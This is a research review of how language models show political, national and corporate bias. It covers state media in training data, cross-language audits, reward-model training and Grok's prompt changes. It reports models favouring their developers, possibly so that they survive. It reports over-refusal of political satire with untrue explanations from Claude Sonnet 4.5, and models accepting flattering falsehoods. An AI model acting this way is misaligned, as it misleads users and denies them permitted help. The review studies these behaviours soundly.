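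Models also favour their makers' products. *Self-Promotion in LLM Recommendations* (Dubash and Friedler, 2026) found that models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google ranked their own company's models an average of 0.2 places higher than benchmark results justified. OpenAI's models did this the most. This preference could have the same cause as a tendency to excuse a developer's misconduct, though the two are different.

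### Three possible causes

Finke and Casper propose three explanations, which could all be partly right. A company may have intentionally trained or instructed its models to protect its reputation. It may have produced the same effect by accident, for example by training on employees' writing, which probably describes the company favorably. Or a model may have developed this goal on its own, because protecting its maker helps it survive or gain influence.

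Published rules don't settle why models treat their developers' controversies as they do. In its constitution for Claude, Anthropic warns against harming the company's reputation through Claude's own actions, but also asks Claude not to privilege the company's interests when helping users. A model could apply the warning too broadly, to news stories, without anyone at Anthropic having intended it. xAI once deliberately instructed Grok to ignore certain criticism of Musk, but instructions in a consumer app wouldn't normally affect a test run through OpenRouter.

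One way to test the explanations is to change which AI system a model identifies itself as. In *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025) had models match positive and negative words with the names of AI systems. GPT-4o paired the positive words with GPT and the negative ones with Gemini 98% of the time on the ChatGPT website, but only 53% of the time, close to chance, through OpenAI's developer interface. Models often failed to identify themselves correctly through that interface. For example, when asked which version of Claude it was, GPT-4o answered that it was Claude 2.0.

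The researchers then added one line to the system prompt stating which model GPT-4o was. Its answers favoured OpenAI over Google 98% of the time when the line identified it as ChatGPT, but 10% of the time when the line identified it as Gemini. More practical questions showed the same pattern, with smaller effects. For example, GPT-4o rated a medical chatbot built on GPT as safer than one built on Gemini when the prompt identified it as ChatGPT, and the reverse when the prompt identified it as Gemini.

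If OpenAI had trained GPT-4o to be loyal to OpenAI in particular, one sentence would probably not have transferred that loyalty to Google. Models may have learned from human writing that people speak well of themselves and their employers, which would explain the result without assuming that models want to survive. Lehr and colleagues found the same preference when they told models that they were "Kingo", an AI system that doesn't exist.

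This mechanism may not explain all of the partiality in *Corporate Loyalty*. Its templates gave models no information about who had made them, yet GPT-4o was partial to OpenAI. If it was as unsure of its identity as in the word test, it must have learned something favourable about OpenAI during training. However, the effect was small, and the two studies may have used different versions of GPT-4o.

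The reassuring result for Google is weaker for the same reason. *Corporate Loyalty* also tested Gemini 2.0 Flash, which favoured Google over OpenAI in the word test once it was told that it was Gemini. Consumer apps usually tell a model its name, so Gemini might be more partial to Google in Google's own app than it was through OpenRouter.

Researchers could separate the causes further by repeating the 206-story experiment with system prompts that name the true developer, a rival or nobody. If the model favored whichever company the prompt named as its developer, its stated identity would be the cause. If it still favored its true developer, training would be the more likely cause. To test whether a model is protecting its own future, researchers could add to some prompts that the scandal might lead to its replacement. A model with that goal should then become more partial, whereas one that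 had only learned to speak well of its developer should change much less.

Determining whether the partiality is deliberate or accidental requires evidence from inside the companies. They could test a model before and after each stage of training to see when the partiality appears, then examine the examples and grading rules used at that stage. Instructions to play down bad news would suggest that it was deliberate. It would more likely be accidental if the training data included a large collection of flattering internal documents, especially if removing them and retraining made the partiality disappear. Finke and Casper invited the companies to investigate and publish their findings, but as of early December 2026 none appears to have responded publicly.

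## National framings and the influence of state media

A government can fill the web with text that AI models later learn from, and so influence models it neither built nor regulates. Tang reported in *Meta Oversight Board study* (2026) that when researchers asked ChatGPT in English whether China is a democracy, it said that China is not generally considered one, but in Chinese it said that "it depends on how you define 'democracy'".

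Most research on national bias in AI models measures tone, agreement with opinions, or refusals, rather than verdicts on factual claims. The closest thing to a test of factual answers is an experiment on how models answer when asked which country owns a disputed territory.

### State-scripted text in training data

The ChatGPT example comes from *State media control influences large language models*, a paper by Waight, Yang and colleagues published in Nature in May 2026. Five of its six studies are about China, where the researchers could trace some propaganda to its source. They had 530,694 newspaper articles based on scripts from the central government, and 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches President Xi Jinping's political thought.

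They looked for copies of these articles in CulturaX, an open collection of web text for training language models. A web page counted as a match if it shared enough five-word sequences with an article. About 3.1 million Chinese-language pages matched, or 1.64% of the total. Among pages that mentioned Chinese leaders or political institutions, the share ranged from 3% to 24%, depending on the keyword.

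When Waight and colleagues searched the web for copies of state text and of Chinese Wikipedia's text in the same way, they found 12 times as many copies of state text. Their higher ratio, about 41, compares the 3.1 million copies of state text found anywhere on the web with only the pages on Chinese Wikipedia's own site. Only 12% of the pages that matched state text were on known government or news sites, so a developer who excluded those sites would still keep most of the copies.

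The makers of commercial models do not publish their training data, so the team tested what the models had memorised. They gave each model the first ten words of each of 1,000 twenty-word phrases typical of the state articles. In January 2025, three GPT models and two Claude models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases nearly word for word, a rate at least as high as for common phrases from other Chinese web pages. The models had therefore probably seen state text in training, but the rates don't measure how much, because the team chose the phrases that a model was most likely to have memorised.

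### An experiment with extra training

To find out whether such text changes a model's answers, Waight and colleagues gave more pretraining (the stage in which a model learns to predict text) to Llama 2 13B, a 2023 Meta model that had been trained on very little Chinese. They made three versions, each trained on up to 64,000 additional Chinese documents. The first used scripted news, the second used unscripted news from state-controlled media, matched for topic and date, and the third used ordinary web pages. GPT-4o then compared each version's answers to 144 prompts about China with those of a Llama model trained without the additional documents.

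After further training on only 6,400 scripted news articles, Llama gave answers in Chinese that were more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's nearly 80% of the time. Training on unscripted state news or extra web pages also made its answers more favourable, but by less. When asked whether China is an autocracy, the original model and the one trained on extra web pages answered yes. The model trained on unscripted state news answered no and described a hybrid system, while the one trained on scripted news answered that China is a democratic country.

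This experiment is the paper's only direct test of whether state media text causes more favourable answers, and it is convincing because the model versions differed only in their extra training documents. The size of the effect is a poor guide to how large it would be in commercial models. Text tends to influence a model more when it comes late in training, and Llama was trained on the state news after nearly everything else. A model already trained on a lot of other Chinese text would probably have changed less.

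The effect was strongest in Chinese. It also spread to Japanese and, more weakly, to Korean, whose written text overlaps less with Chinese. There was some effect in English too. If state text has influenced commercial models in the same way, their answers about China should be more favourable in Chinese than in English.

### The same question in two languages

The team put the same political questions to GPT-3.5 in both languages in November 2023. Nine research assistants compared the answers in pairs, with one answer in each pair translated so they couldn't tell which language it came from. They judged the answer originally in Chinese to be more favourable to China 75.3% of the time. For questions not about China, the figure was 52.8%, close to chance.

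With an AI judge and a slightly different set of questions, the figure in 2024 ranged from 68.8% for Claude Sonnet to 88.2% for Claude Opus. Real users' questions about Xi or the Communist Party produced the same pattern.

These audits show that the language of a question changes the answer, but not that state media are the reason. People who write in Chinese may be kinder to China for other reasons, and people who write in English may be unusually critical of it. However, in several models the Chinese answers were also more favourable to Russia and North Korea, with no clear pattern for the United States or Britain, which does point towards state media. The audits also don't show which answer is more accurate. A checker could be too lenient on Beijing in Chinese, too harsh in English, or both.

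To see whether the pattern extends beyond China, the team chose 37 countries that each have at least 70% of the speakers of their main language, such as Vietnam, Turkmenistan and Norway. In early 2025 they put about 134 questions per country to two GPT and two Claude models, in English and in the local language. The less press freedom a country had, the more the local-language answers tended to be kinder to its government than the English ones. In the countries with the freest press, the answers differed little between languages, or were slightly harsher in the local language.

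The comparison across countries is correlational. Countries with little press freedom differ from Norway in many other ways, including how much is on the web in their languages. The team also asked the models about the United States and China in the same languages, and the pattern did not appear. This ruled out one alternative explanation, that models are more positive about everything in those languages. But censorship could produce the same result without any state articles in the training data, if people are afraid to criticise their government online.

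All these tests used models that are now old. Waight and colleagues have since repeated three of the studies with models from 2026, after two more years of development, on a website built by Solomon Messing, a co-author of the paper. Across 38 countries, the correlation between press freedom and favourable answers in the local language was very strong, at −0.89. Every newer model was still more favourable to China's leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English, and the newer models completed far more of the memorised state phrases than the older ones.

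DeepSeek V4 Pro gave the most favourable answers about China of nine models, in both English and Chinese. Exposure to Chinese-language media is a less complete explanation when the answers are favourable in both languages. DeepSeek is a Chinese company under Chinese regulation, so its later training may matter more. For the other models, the influence may well be unintended. According to Tang, the researchers found no evidence that governments had deliberately tried to change what chatbots say, but they expect governments to try.

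### An audit with the opposite result

The name-swapping audit by Elbouanani and colleagues tested how harshly models label accusations and found lower scores for China and Russia in their own languages. This seems to contradict the previous finding, but the two teams measured different things.

| | Waight and colleagues | Elbouanani and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Answer an open question about a government | Label a sentence that already describes what happened |
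| Models | GPT and Claude | Open-weight models from Meta, Alibaba, Mistral and Cohere |
| Outcome | Which language gives the kinder answer | How one country compares with others in the same sentence |

The difference in tasks is probably the most important. To answer an open question about the Communist Party, a model has to rely on its training data about the party, and much of that data in Chinese follows the official line. State media have less room to influence how a model labels a sentence about a broken treaty, because the input contains most of the relevant facts.

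An earlier study by the same group, *Analyzing Political Bias in LLMs via Target-Oriented Sentiment Classification*, supports this explanation. It put the names of 1,319 politicians into 450 sentences from European news and translated the sentences into five other languages. Seven models then rated how positive each sentence was about the politician. The names affected the ratings less in Chinese, Russian and Arabic than in English, French and Spanish, but in every language the models rated politicians on the left more positively than those on the right. One of the models was GPT-4o mini, so the contrast with Waight and colleagues probably isn't explained only by who made the models. However, this evidence is about bias between left and right, not bias about China and Russia.

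The scoring could also produce a contradiction where none exists. Elbouanani and colleagues scored each country by its distance from the average country, in standard deviations. In an invented example, China is 0.10 points below average in English, where the standard deviation is 0.20, so it scores −0.5. In Chinese it is only 0.06 points below average, but the standard deviation is also 0.06, so it scores −1. China is closer to the average in Chinese, yet its score is lower. And if a model rated every country more favorably in Chinese by the same amount, China's score would not change.

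Both findings can therefore be right. Giving the same models both tasks would show how much of the conflict comes from the task and how much from the models, but nobody appears to have done this.

### State media from 136 countries

China is one of many countries whose state media end up in training data. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (Li, Haider and colleagues, 2026) collected 118 million articles in 114 languages from FineWeb, another large collection of web text for training. The sources include editorially independent public broadcasters, such as the BBC, and outlets whose content a government controls, such as Russia's RT.

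Among English-language pages from state media, the share from controlled outlets rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025. Over the same period, state media as a whole shrank from 0.36% of all English pages to 0.19%, so controlled outlets' share of all English pages rose only slightly, from about 0.14% to 0.18%. Their share of state media pages has risen sharply since 2024, mainly because independent outlets blocked the software that collects pages for training data, while controlled outlets mostly did not.

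Li and colleagues also applied each outlet's 2025 classification to every earlier year. This affects Voice of America and its sister stations, which the underlying database reclassified from independent to controlled in 2025. With the 2022 classifications, the share of controlled outlets still rose from 33% to 82%.

State media make up a much larger share of pages in languages with little text online. They account for 17.8% of the Uyghur pages and 7.8% of the Belarusian ones, and controlled outlets supply nearly 60% of the state media pages in both languages. A high share isn't always a sign of propaganda. State media account for 7.7% of the Norwegian Nynorsk pages, all of which come from independent broadcasters.

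For Chinese, the share is 0.2%, far below the 1.64% that Waight and colleagues found. Copying probably explains much of the gap, because Li and colleagues counted pages on the outlets' own websites, whereas Waight and colleagues counted copies anywhere. The two teams also used different collections and different lists of articles.

### Who owns a disputed territory

Li and colleagues also tested what happens when a model reads state media while answering. They used 720 questions about 251 disputed territories, in English and in the languages of the countries that claim them. For example, they asked the models in Russian, Ukrainian and English whether Crimea belongs to Russia or Ukraine. They took the reference answers from Wikipedia. The models were GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.1 8B and Command-R 35B, all from 2024.

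Russian and Ukrainian reports of the same event can differ in a single verb. In English-language articles, Russian outlets wrote that Crimea "rejoined Russia", while Ukrainian outlets wrote that Russia "annexed" it. A model that is given only one side's articles may fail to mention that the other side describes the event differently.

The team measured bias as the relative difference between two rates of agreement with the reference:

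bias = (agreement in the controlling country's language − agreement in the other claimants' languages) / agreement in the other claimants' languages

If a model named the country in control 80% of the time in that country's own language and 50% of the time in its rivals' languages, its bias would be 60%. When Llama and Command-R read only the English-language state media of the country whose language the question was in, their bias exceeded 100%, meaning they named the controlling country more than twice as often in its own language as in its rivals'.

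State media in local languages had a weaker effect. This may be because articles for foreign readers argue a country's case more forcefully, or because the models are more easily persuaded in English.

Mixing articles from all the claimants made the answers more consistent across languages but not more accurate. Across all the tests, state media lowered agreement with the reference answers in eight of 16 set-ups and raised it in two, while reading Wikipedia raised it in seven of eight. That comparison unfairly favored Wikipedia, which also supplied the reference answers.

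This test comes closer to fact-checking than the other research on national bias because each question has a reference answer. But "belongs to" can mean control on the ground or a legal right, and these meanings give different answers for Crimea. The test also gave models only state media, whereas a real search returns a mixture of sources. The risk from state media varies by language. Carragher and Carley found that AI systems cited state-controlled outlets more often when users asked in a country's own language, mainly in Russian and Chinese.

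### Favourite leaders and false claims

If state-produced text leads a model to describe a government more favourably, it could also make the model more likely to accept false claims that flatter that government. Chang, Weener and colleagues (2025) looked for this link in *Do language models favor their home countries?*, published in the Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review. In March 2025 they asked models from OpenAI, DeepSeek, xAI and Mistral to rate six leaders from 1 (very unfavourable) to 5 (very favourable).

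The models did not generally favour their home countries. All four rated Emmanuel Macron, Joe Biden and Volodymyr Zelenskyy positively, and Vladimir Putin and Donald Trump negatively. Mistral, a French company, did not rate Macron higher than the other models did. xAI's Grok was very positive about Zelenskyy, whom Elon Musk had criticised. DeepSeek was the only model that didn't rate Xi Jinping negatively, and it rated him higher in simplified Chinese, the script used in mainland China. But it rated Macron higher than Xi, and Taiwan and Japan higher than China.

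To test the link with false claims, the team told DeepSeek and the OpenAI model how favourably to view a leader, on the same scale. They then asked how far each model agreed with a dozen false or misleading statements, two for each leader. These included a flattering claim that Putin rides bears and a hostile claim that Xi was under house arrest during a coup.

The more favourable the assigned view of a leader, the more both models agreed with flattering falsehoods about that leader. Their agreement with hostile falsehoods was less predictable. The OpenAI model's changed much less, and DeepSeek's hardly changed when the target was Xi or Macron. Chang and colleagues conclude that flattering propaganda may get past a model's safeguards more easily than attacks do.

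The experiment is weak evidence that a model's own preferences lead it to accept false claims. A model told to adore Putin may agree that he rides bears because it is role-playing. Some of the statements were also closer to opinions than to factual claims, such as the one calling Biden the most competent president at international relations. The team could have avoided the role-playing problem by testing the models with their existing preferences, checking whether DeepSeek, which favours Xi more than rival models do, also accepted more falsehoods in his favour.

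### Statements from "a person from China"

The nationality of the person making a claim can also affect how a model judges it. In *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, Germani and Spitale (2025) ran a substitution test that changed only the supposed author of a statement. OpenAI's o3-mini, DeepSeek Reasoner, Grok 2 and a Mistral model each wrote 50 statements on each of 24 topics, including healthcare, COVID-19 and the war in Ukraine, for a total of 4,800. All four models then rated how far they agreed with every statement under ten conditions, producing 192,000 ratings. One condition gave no source. The others attributed the statement to an AI model or to a person, who was sometimes identified as French, American or Chinese.

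When the raters were given no source, average agreement was above 90% for every combination of rater and writer. This is partly to be expected, because the models were judging text written by models much like themselves. Still, it suggests that their views differ less than their developers' public images imply.

When the statement came from "a person from China", all four models agreed less. The effect was larger on politics and international relations.

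| Model | Change in agreement, compared with no source |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek Reasoner | −24.4 points |
| Grok 2 | −14.2 points |
| Mistral | −4.5 points (not statistically significant) |
| o3-mini | −2.6 points |

Germani and Spitale call this an anti-Chinese bias, though a Chinese model, DeepSeek, showed it most strongly. DeepSeek's explanations suggest a different reading. One statement, written by Grok, argued that the world should recognise Taiwan as an independent state. DeepSeek gave it 85% when the author was "a person" and 0% when the author was "a person from China". Its explanation was that a Chinese person would be expected to support the One-China principle, Beijing's position that Taiwan is part of China. DeepSeek also gave 0% to a similar statement when told that it had written it, compared with 50% when no source was named.

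DeepSeek may therefore have judged Chinese speakers by whether they followed their government's position, rather than penalizing them for being Chinese. If so, the effect should weaken or reverse for statements that Beijing would endorse. The results by topic partly fit this explanation. DeepSeek's agreement with statements from a Chinese person fell by 23.2 points on Ukraine but rose by 1.2 points on Gaza. The explanation fits Grok 2 less well, since its American developer has no obvious reason to enforce Beijing's views.

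Either way, a fact-checker that behaved like DeepSeek did here would be less likely to accept a Chinese dissident's claims about China if the dissident was named as the source. The test does not establish that this would happen, because the models rated their agreement with arguments, many of them about what governments should do. A fact-checker would have to judge factual claims, such as whether a particular protest took place.

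### Swapping the aggressor and the victim

Models also treat the same act differently depending on which country commits it. For *Poli-Bias*, Abboud, Djuhera and colleagues (2026) wrote 61 imaginary scenarios of war crimes, genocide and other violations of international law. Each scenario had two versions with the countries' roles swapped and all other facts the same, for example China attacking Taiwan and Taiwan attacking China. The models had to classify the act legally, rate its severity, defend the aggressor or defend the target.

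The team tested seven open-weight models on 800 pairs each. Claude Opus 4.5 scored every pair of answers from 0 to 3 on each of five kinds of inconsistency: loaded wording, severity, depth of argument, legal standards and blame. Total scores could range from 0 (identical treatment) to 15.

Two long answers will always differ somewhat, so the study included as controls pairs of invented countries and pairs with no recent conflict, such as France and Germany. All seven models were more inconsistent about countries in conflict or political tension than about the controls, by between 0.50 points (Google's Gemma 4 31B) and 2.11 points (Alibaba's Qwen3.5 122B). Swapping the countries in a prompt also raised inconsistency more than rewording its first sentence did, by 1.24 points for countries in conflict or tension and 0.57 for the controls.

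The China and Taiwan pair had the highest average score for uneven answers, 5.33, just ahead of Russia and Ukraine. The two Qwen models gave especially uneven answers when China was involved. Greece and Turkey scored only 3.13, so a long-standing dispute doesn't always produce very uneven answers.

Most of these scores measure tone and legal argument, but models sometimes came close to a factual verdict by rejecting the scenario itself, for instance by calling the events factually wrong. Qwen3.5 122B did this for only one of the two countries in 22.3% of the pairs involving conflict or tension, and the larger Qwen3.5 397B did so in 14.2%. No other model exceeded 2.8%. When Abboud and colleagues excluded pairs with a rejected scenario, the 122B model's average score fell from 4.96 to 3.27.

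A fact-checker with this habit might dismiss a report of an atrocity by one army and investigate the same report about another. Some of the difference could be reasonable, because a Taiwanese attack on China is less likely than the reverse and a checker could fairly want more evidence for it. But these scenarios were hypothetical and set in the future, so the model had no evidence that they were false. Telling the models to accept the scenario as given reduced the unevenness in both Qwen models, which suggests judgements of plausibility caused part of it.

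### Refusing to criticise governments

A model can also favour a government by declining to criticise it. The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) tested this in March 2026. The board is an independent body, funded by Meta through a trust, that reviews Meta's content decisions. The board asked ten models, in English and from an Australian internet address, to write protest flyers and satirical limericks about leaders and governments in ten places. Five of these places actively enforce laws against criticising the authorities: Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey. The other five were Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States.

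On average, the models refused 34% of the requests about the restrictive countries and 14% of those about the permissive ones, but individual models differed widely.

| Model | Refusals, permissive places | Refusals, restrictive places |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 16% | 59% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 7% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1% | 30% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 30% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23% | 24% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 0% |
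| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0% |

The models' explanations were often untrue. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused four of five requests to write a flyer against Turkey's president, and once said this applied to "any political figure, regardless of country". But it wrote all five flyers requested against Donald Trump.

Taiwan strongly protects free speech, yet Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 47.5% of requests about it, compared with 7.5% for the other permissive places. Claude Opus 4.1 refused 82.5% and 47.5%, respectively. These results complicate the idea that models copy a country's speech laws. The Claude models may refuse based on how sensitive a topic seems, whether or not a law forbids discussing it. The report's Taiwan figures for the Google, DeepSeek and OpenAI models conflict with its main results, apparently because some rows are mislabeled.

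Concern for the user's safety may be another reason. The board also asked for yes-or-no opinions, and the models were more likely to advise against protesting in restrictive countries. The model's reasoning mentioned risk in 57% of the answers advising against protest in those countries, compared with 12% for permissive ones. Advice not to protest in Saudi Arabia therefore doesn't imply approval of its rulers. DeepSeek's answers about its home country are harder to explain this way. All 60 answers in which V3.2 gave an opinion on China's leaders and institutions were favourable, including those on whether they had done a good job.

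None of the board's questions asked whether a claim was true. A model that refuses to write a flyer against Thailand's king might still answer correctly if asked whether a Thai court had jailed someone for insulting him. In fact-checking, the equivalent problem would be a model abstaining more often on claims about restrictive governments. Researchers could test for this by asking models for verdicts on equally well-documented claims about the same ten places and comparing how often each model declined to answer for each place.

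## How training and instructions create or reduce these tendencies

State media in a model's pretraining data can make its answers more favorable to a government. After pretraining, developers use examples, ratings or rules to shape how the model answers, a stage called post-training. The company that runs the finished chatbot also writes a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model receives before the user's question. Post-training and the system prompt can each add or reduce a political lean, and a new system prompt can do so within a day.

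### How ratings become behaviour

Much post-training starts with people comparing answers. Suppose a model writes two fact-checks of the same claim about unemployment, one calling it "false" and the other "misleading", and a rater picks the better one. The developer collects thousands of such choices and uses them to train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answer raters will prefer. The reward model gives each answer a score, r. The usual formula for the chance that answer a beats answer b is:

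1 / (1 + exp(−(r_a − r_b)))

If a and b have equal scores, the chance that a is preferred is 50%. If a scores 0.4 more than b, exp(−0.4) is about 0.67, so the chance is 1/(1 + 0.67), or about 60%. Conversely, if 60% of raters prefer the "false" verdict, training will push its score about 0.4 above the other verdict's.

The developer then trains the original model to write answers that get high scores, which can turn a mild preference among raters into a strong tendency in the model. Developers usually include a penalty, with weight β, for drifting too far from the starting model. The model with the best score after this penalty has odds of giving verdict a rather than b that are exp((r_a − r_b)/β) times the starting odds, where r_a and r_b are the scores for the two verdicts. If the scores differ by 0.4 and β is 0.1, that is exp(4), or about 55. A model that began by giving the two verdicts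 equally often would end up giving the more popular one 98% of the time, although four raters in ten preferred the other. Real training usually stops short of this limit, but it shifts the model in the same direction.

A reward model can be trained on raters' comparisons of answers without anyone checking whether a claim about unemployment, for example, is true. A rater with two minutes per comparison may choose the more confident answer, or the one that fits their politics. If most raters support the same party, the reward model will learn some of that party's preferences along with a preference for clear writing.

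### A left lean from truthfulness data

In *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) found that models trained on plain facts still leaned left. This suggests that raters' politics are not the only cause of the lean.

"On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models" examines whether training reward models to favor true statements also makes them favor left-leaning ones. The researchers had GPT-3.5 Turbo write 13,855 pairs of left-leaning and right-leaning statements, with each pair on the same topic. Three existing reward models, which other developers had trained on ordinary human preferences, all gave the left-leaning statements higher scores on average. The researchers then trained their own reward models to score true statements above false ones, using four datasets: questions that people often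 get wrong because of common misconceptions, facts from Wikipedia, school science, and obvious facts and falsehoods written by AI. They trained three sizes of Pythia, an open model from 2023, on each dataset. In 11 of the 12 combinations, left-leaning statements scored higher, and the larger models usually leaned further left.

The lean was small and depended on the topic. It was largest on labour unions, where the paper's regression implies a score gap of about 0.23. If the scores use the formula's scale, the left-leaning statement would be preferred about 56% of the time. On taxes and the death penalty, the right-leaning statements scored higher.

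Political content in the datasets is unlikely to have caused the lean, because there was very little of it (about 2% of one dataset and less than 1% of the others) and Fulay and colleagues removed what they found before training. Writing style probably explains part of the lean at most. If false statements and right-leaning statements both used words like "not" more often, a reward model might penalise the word and seem to penalise the politics. The team tested this by training a simple model that uses only short sequences of words. It reproduced the lean on the AI-written facts but showed no clear pattern on the other three datasets.

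The cause is not yet known. Pythia may have learned in pretraining to associate scientific writing with left-leaning positions on climate, so that rewarding one also rewards the other. The left-leaning statements GPT-3.5 wrote may also have been more plausible than the right-leaning ones. Asking committed supporters of each side to write the statements would test that.

Fulay and colleagues scored political statements rather than verdicts on factual claims, and they never used their reward models to train a chatbot. Later work sometimes overgeneralizes their finding. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (Phan, Kim and colleagues, 2026), for example, cites it as evidence that truthfulness training itself causes a left-leaning bias. Post-training also does not always add bias. In the audit of accusations by Elbouanani and colleagues, names had less effect on instruction-tuned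 models.

### Models and their makers' politics

Developers decide which raters to hire and which answers to reward, so their models may come to share their outlook. Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2024) looked for signs of this in 19 models from the United States, China, Russia, Europe and the Middle East. Their paper, *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators*, appeared in npj Artificial Intelligence in January 2026.

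The team asked each model to describe 3,991 political figures in each of the UN's six official languages that it supported, using plain prompts such as "Tell me about Edward Snowden". In a new conversation, the same model read the description and rated how positive the writer seemed about the person.

American models answering in English were more favorable to Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists, while Chinese models answering in Chinese were more favorable to Soviet, North Korean, Russian and Chinese leaders. That comparison mixes the effect of the developer with the effect of the language, but models from different regions still differed when their results were averaged over languages. Among American models, Google's Gemini was more favorable to figures associated with inclusion and sustainability, and Grok to those associated with national sovereignty and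 central authority.

The paper's title claims more than its data can support. Buyl and colleagues did not measure the ideology of anyone at the companies, and they say they did not try to identify causes. Grok's position also depends on the measure used. In a Stanford study whose questions the Washington Post later reused, more than 10,000 Americans rated answers from 24 models by eight companies, and they saw xAI as the company with the second most left-leaning models (Harrison, 2025, *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics*).

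Comparing a model before and after post-training is a better way to find the cause. Such comparisons of open-weight models suggest that post-training often makes a model more favourable to its developer's country or region. But like the ratings of political figures, these comparisons don't measure how models judge factual claims.

### Political personas in content moderation

An operator can change a model's politics without training it, by assigning it a persona. Civelli, Bernardelle and colleagues (2025) did this in *Ideology-Based LLMs for Content Moderation*, starting with 200,000 short descriptions of invented people. Six open-weight models took the Political Compass Test as each person, and the researchers kept 400 of the most extreme personas for each model. The models then adopted those personas and judged whether texts or memes were hateful.

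Adding a persona barely changed overall accuracy for most models. Qwen2.5 32B, for example, was right on 80.8% of texts without a persona and 81.3% with one. A small vision model was the exception, falling from 63.8% to 57.3% on memes.

The personas' politics mattered much more on 688 Reddit posts that attacked political groups. All of these posts were labelled hateful in the dataset, so a perfect moderator would have flagged every one. The table shows the share that Llama 3.1 70B flagged.

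| Target of the post | Left-wing personas | Right-wing personas |
|---|---|---|
| Liberals | 69.6% | 51.0% |
| Left-wingers | 61.2% | 41.4% |
| Republicans | 55.5% | 68.0% |
| Right-wingers | 63.1% | 75.9% |

Both kinds of persona were better at spotting attacks on their own side. But the smaller Llama 3.1 8B flagged more posts about every group when it had a left-wing persona.

The set contained no harmless political posts, so the result shows which attacks the personas missed but not whether they wrongly flagged fair criticism. The personas also judged whether posts were hateful, not whether they were true. Partisan instructions may do less damage when the model has to consult evidence, since the partisan fact-checkers built by He, Horne and Nevo were still mostly right.

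The University of Queensland's *How AI bias can creep into online content moderation* (2026) reports that the researchers want neutral arbiters to oversee high-stakes moderation. But finding arbiters whom both sides accept as neutral is much of the original problem.

### What happened when xAI changed Grok's instructions

Real system prompts are usually less blunt than "you are a left-wing activist", but one line can be enough to bias a model, as Grok showed in 2025. In February, users found that Grok's system prompt included the instruction to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* (Nolan, 2025) reports that Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, said an employee had added the line without asking anyone, thinking it would help. He added that the employee had come from OpenAI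 and had not yet absorbed xAI's culture, that Musk was not involved, and that xAI removed the line as soon as people pointed it out.

Of all the documented changes, this one could most directly have altered a factual verdict. A fact-checker can look up whether Musk has spread a particular false claim. A model that must ignore every source saying he has will find only evidence that he hasn't, so it could reach the wrong answer even if its reasoning is sound.

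On 14 May, Grok began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies about unrelated subjects. The South African government says there is no evidence of such persecution (Kachwala, 2025, *Musk's xAI updates Grok chatbot after 'white genocide' comments*). xAI again blamed an unauthorised change, which it said "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic" (quoted by IT-Online). The company promised to publish Grok's system prompts and to have staff monitor its answers around the clock.

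In an official change in July, xAI told Grok to assume that "subjective viewpoints sourced from the media are biased" and not to avoid politically incorrect claims it could substantiate, Fortune (2025) reported. Within days, Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI apologised and temporarily withdrew the prompt, but by 11 July it had told Grok not to trust the mainstream media blindly. The Decoder, summarising a New York Times analysis, reports that Grok said on 8 July that there were "potentially infinite" genders and on 11 July that there were only two. On 15 July, xAI brought back an earlier prompt that allowed politically incorrect answers.

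Grok's searches for Musk's posts seem to have had a different cause, because no known instruction called for them. xAI said that when users asked "What do you think?", Grok 4 reasoned that an AI has no opinions, but identified itself as xAI's model and searched for what the company or Musk had said so that it could align its answer with theirs. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) had already suggested that the behaviour was probably unintended. It resembles GPT-4o's behaviour in an experiment by Lehr and colleagues, where the model favoured whichever company it was told had made it. xAI responded by changing the prompt, according to The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025).

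Users caught the February instruction because they could read the prompt, which is a good argument for publishing prompts. But a published prompt may be incomplete. xAI blamed the antisemitic posts partly on a line telling Grok not to be afraid of offending "people who are politically correct", and Willison could not find that line in the history of xAI's published prompts.

It is unclear how much these episodes changed Grok's fact-checks. Renault and colleagues found a gap between its verdicts on Republican and Democratic posts, but they averaged it over a period that includes all the episodes. Comparing verdicts from just before and just after each change would show whether the gap temporarily narrowed.

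### What the neutrality rules cover

Developers and the US government have also written rules meant to keep models politically neutral. OpenAI's rules are in its Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave. Anthropic's are in its constitution for Claude and in its chatbot's system prompt. xAI's are in Grok's system prompts, and the July 2025 version is the best documented.

In July 2025, President Trump signed an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, that tells federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles, "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality". The order does not apply to the chatbots that companies offer the public.

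| Rule | Opinions and values | Factual verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Model Spec (2025) | Describe significant views fairly | Be accurate, and give more weight to well-supported views |
| Anthropic, constitution (January 2026) | Be balanced and reticent where informed people disagree | Say plainly what the evidence shows where it is clear |
| xAI, Grok prompt (July 2025) | Treat viewpoints from the media as biased | Make politically incorrect claims if they are well substantiated |
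| US executive order (July 2025) | Do not favour "ideological dogmas" | Be truthful, and acknowledge uncertainty |

All four therefore cover factual verdicts to some extent. But they depend on the model to decide whether a claim is a matter of fact or opinion, which the parties often dispute. One example is whether Biden's yes vote in 2002 was a vote for war. A model that treats this as a question of fact will give a verdict, while one that treats it as a matter of opinion will describe both sides. A model that more often treated one party's falsehoods as opinions could follow any of these rules exactly and still favour that party.

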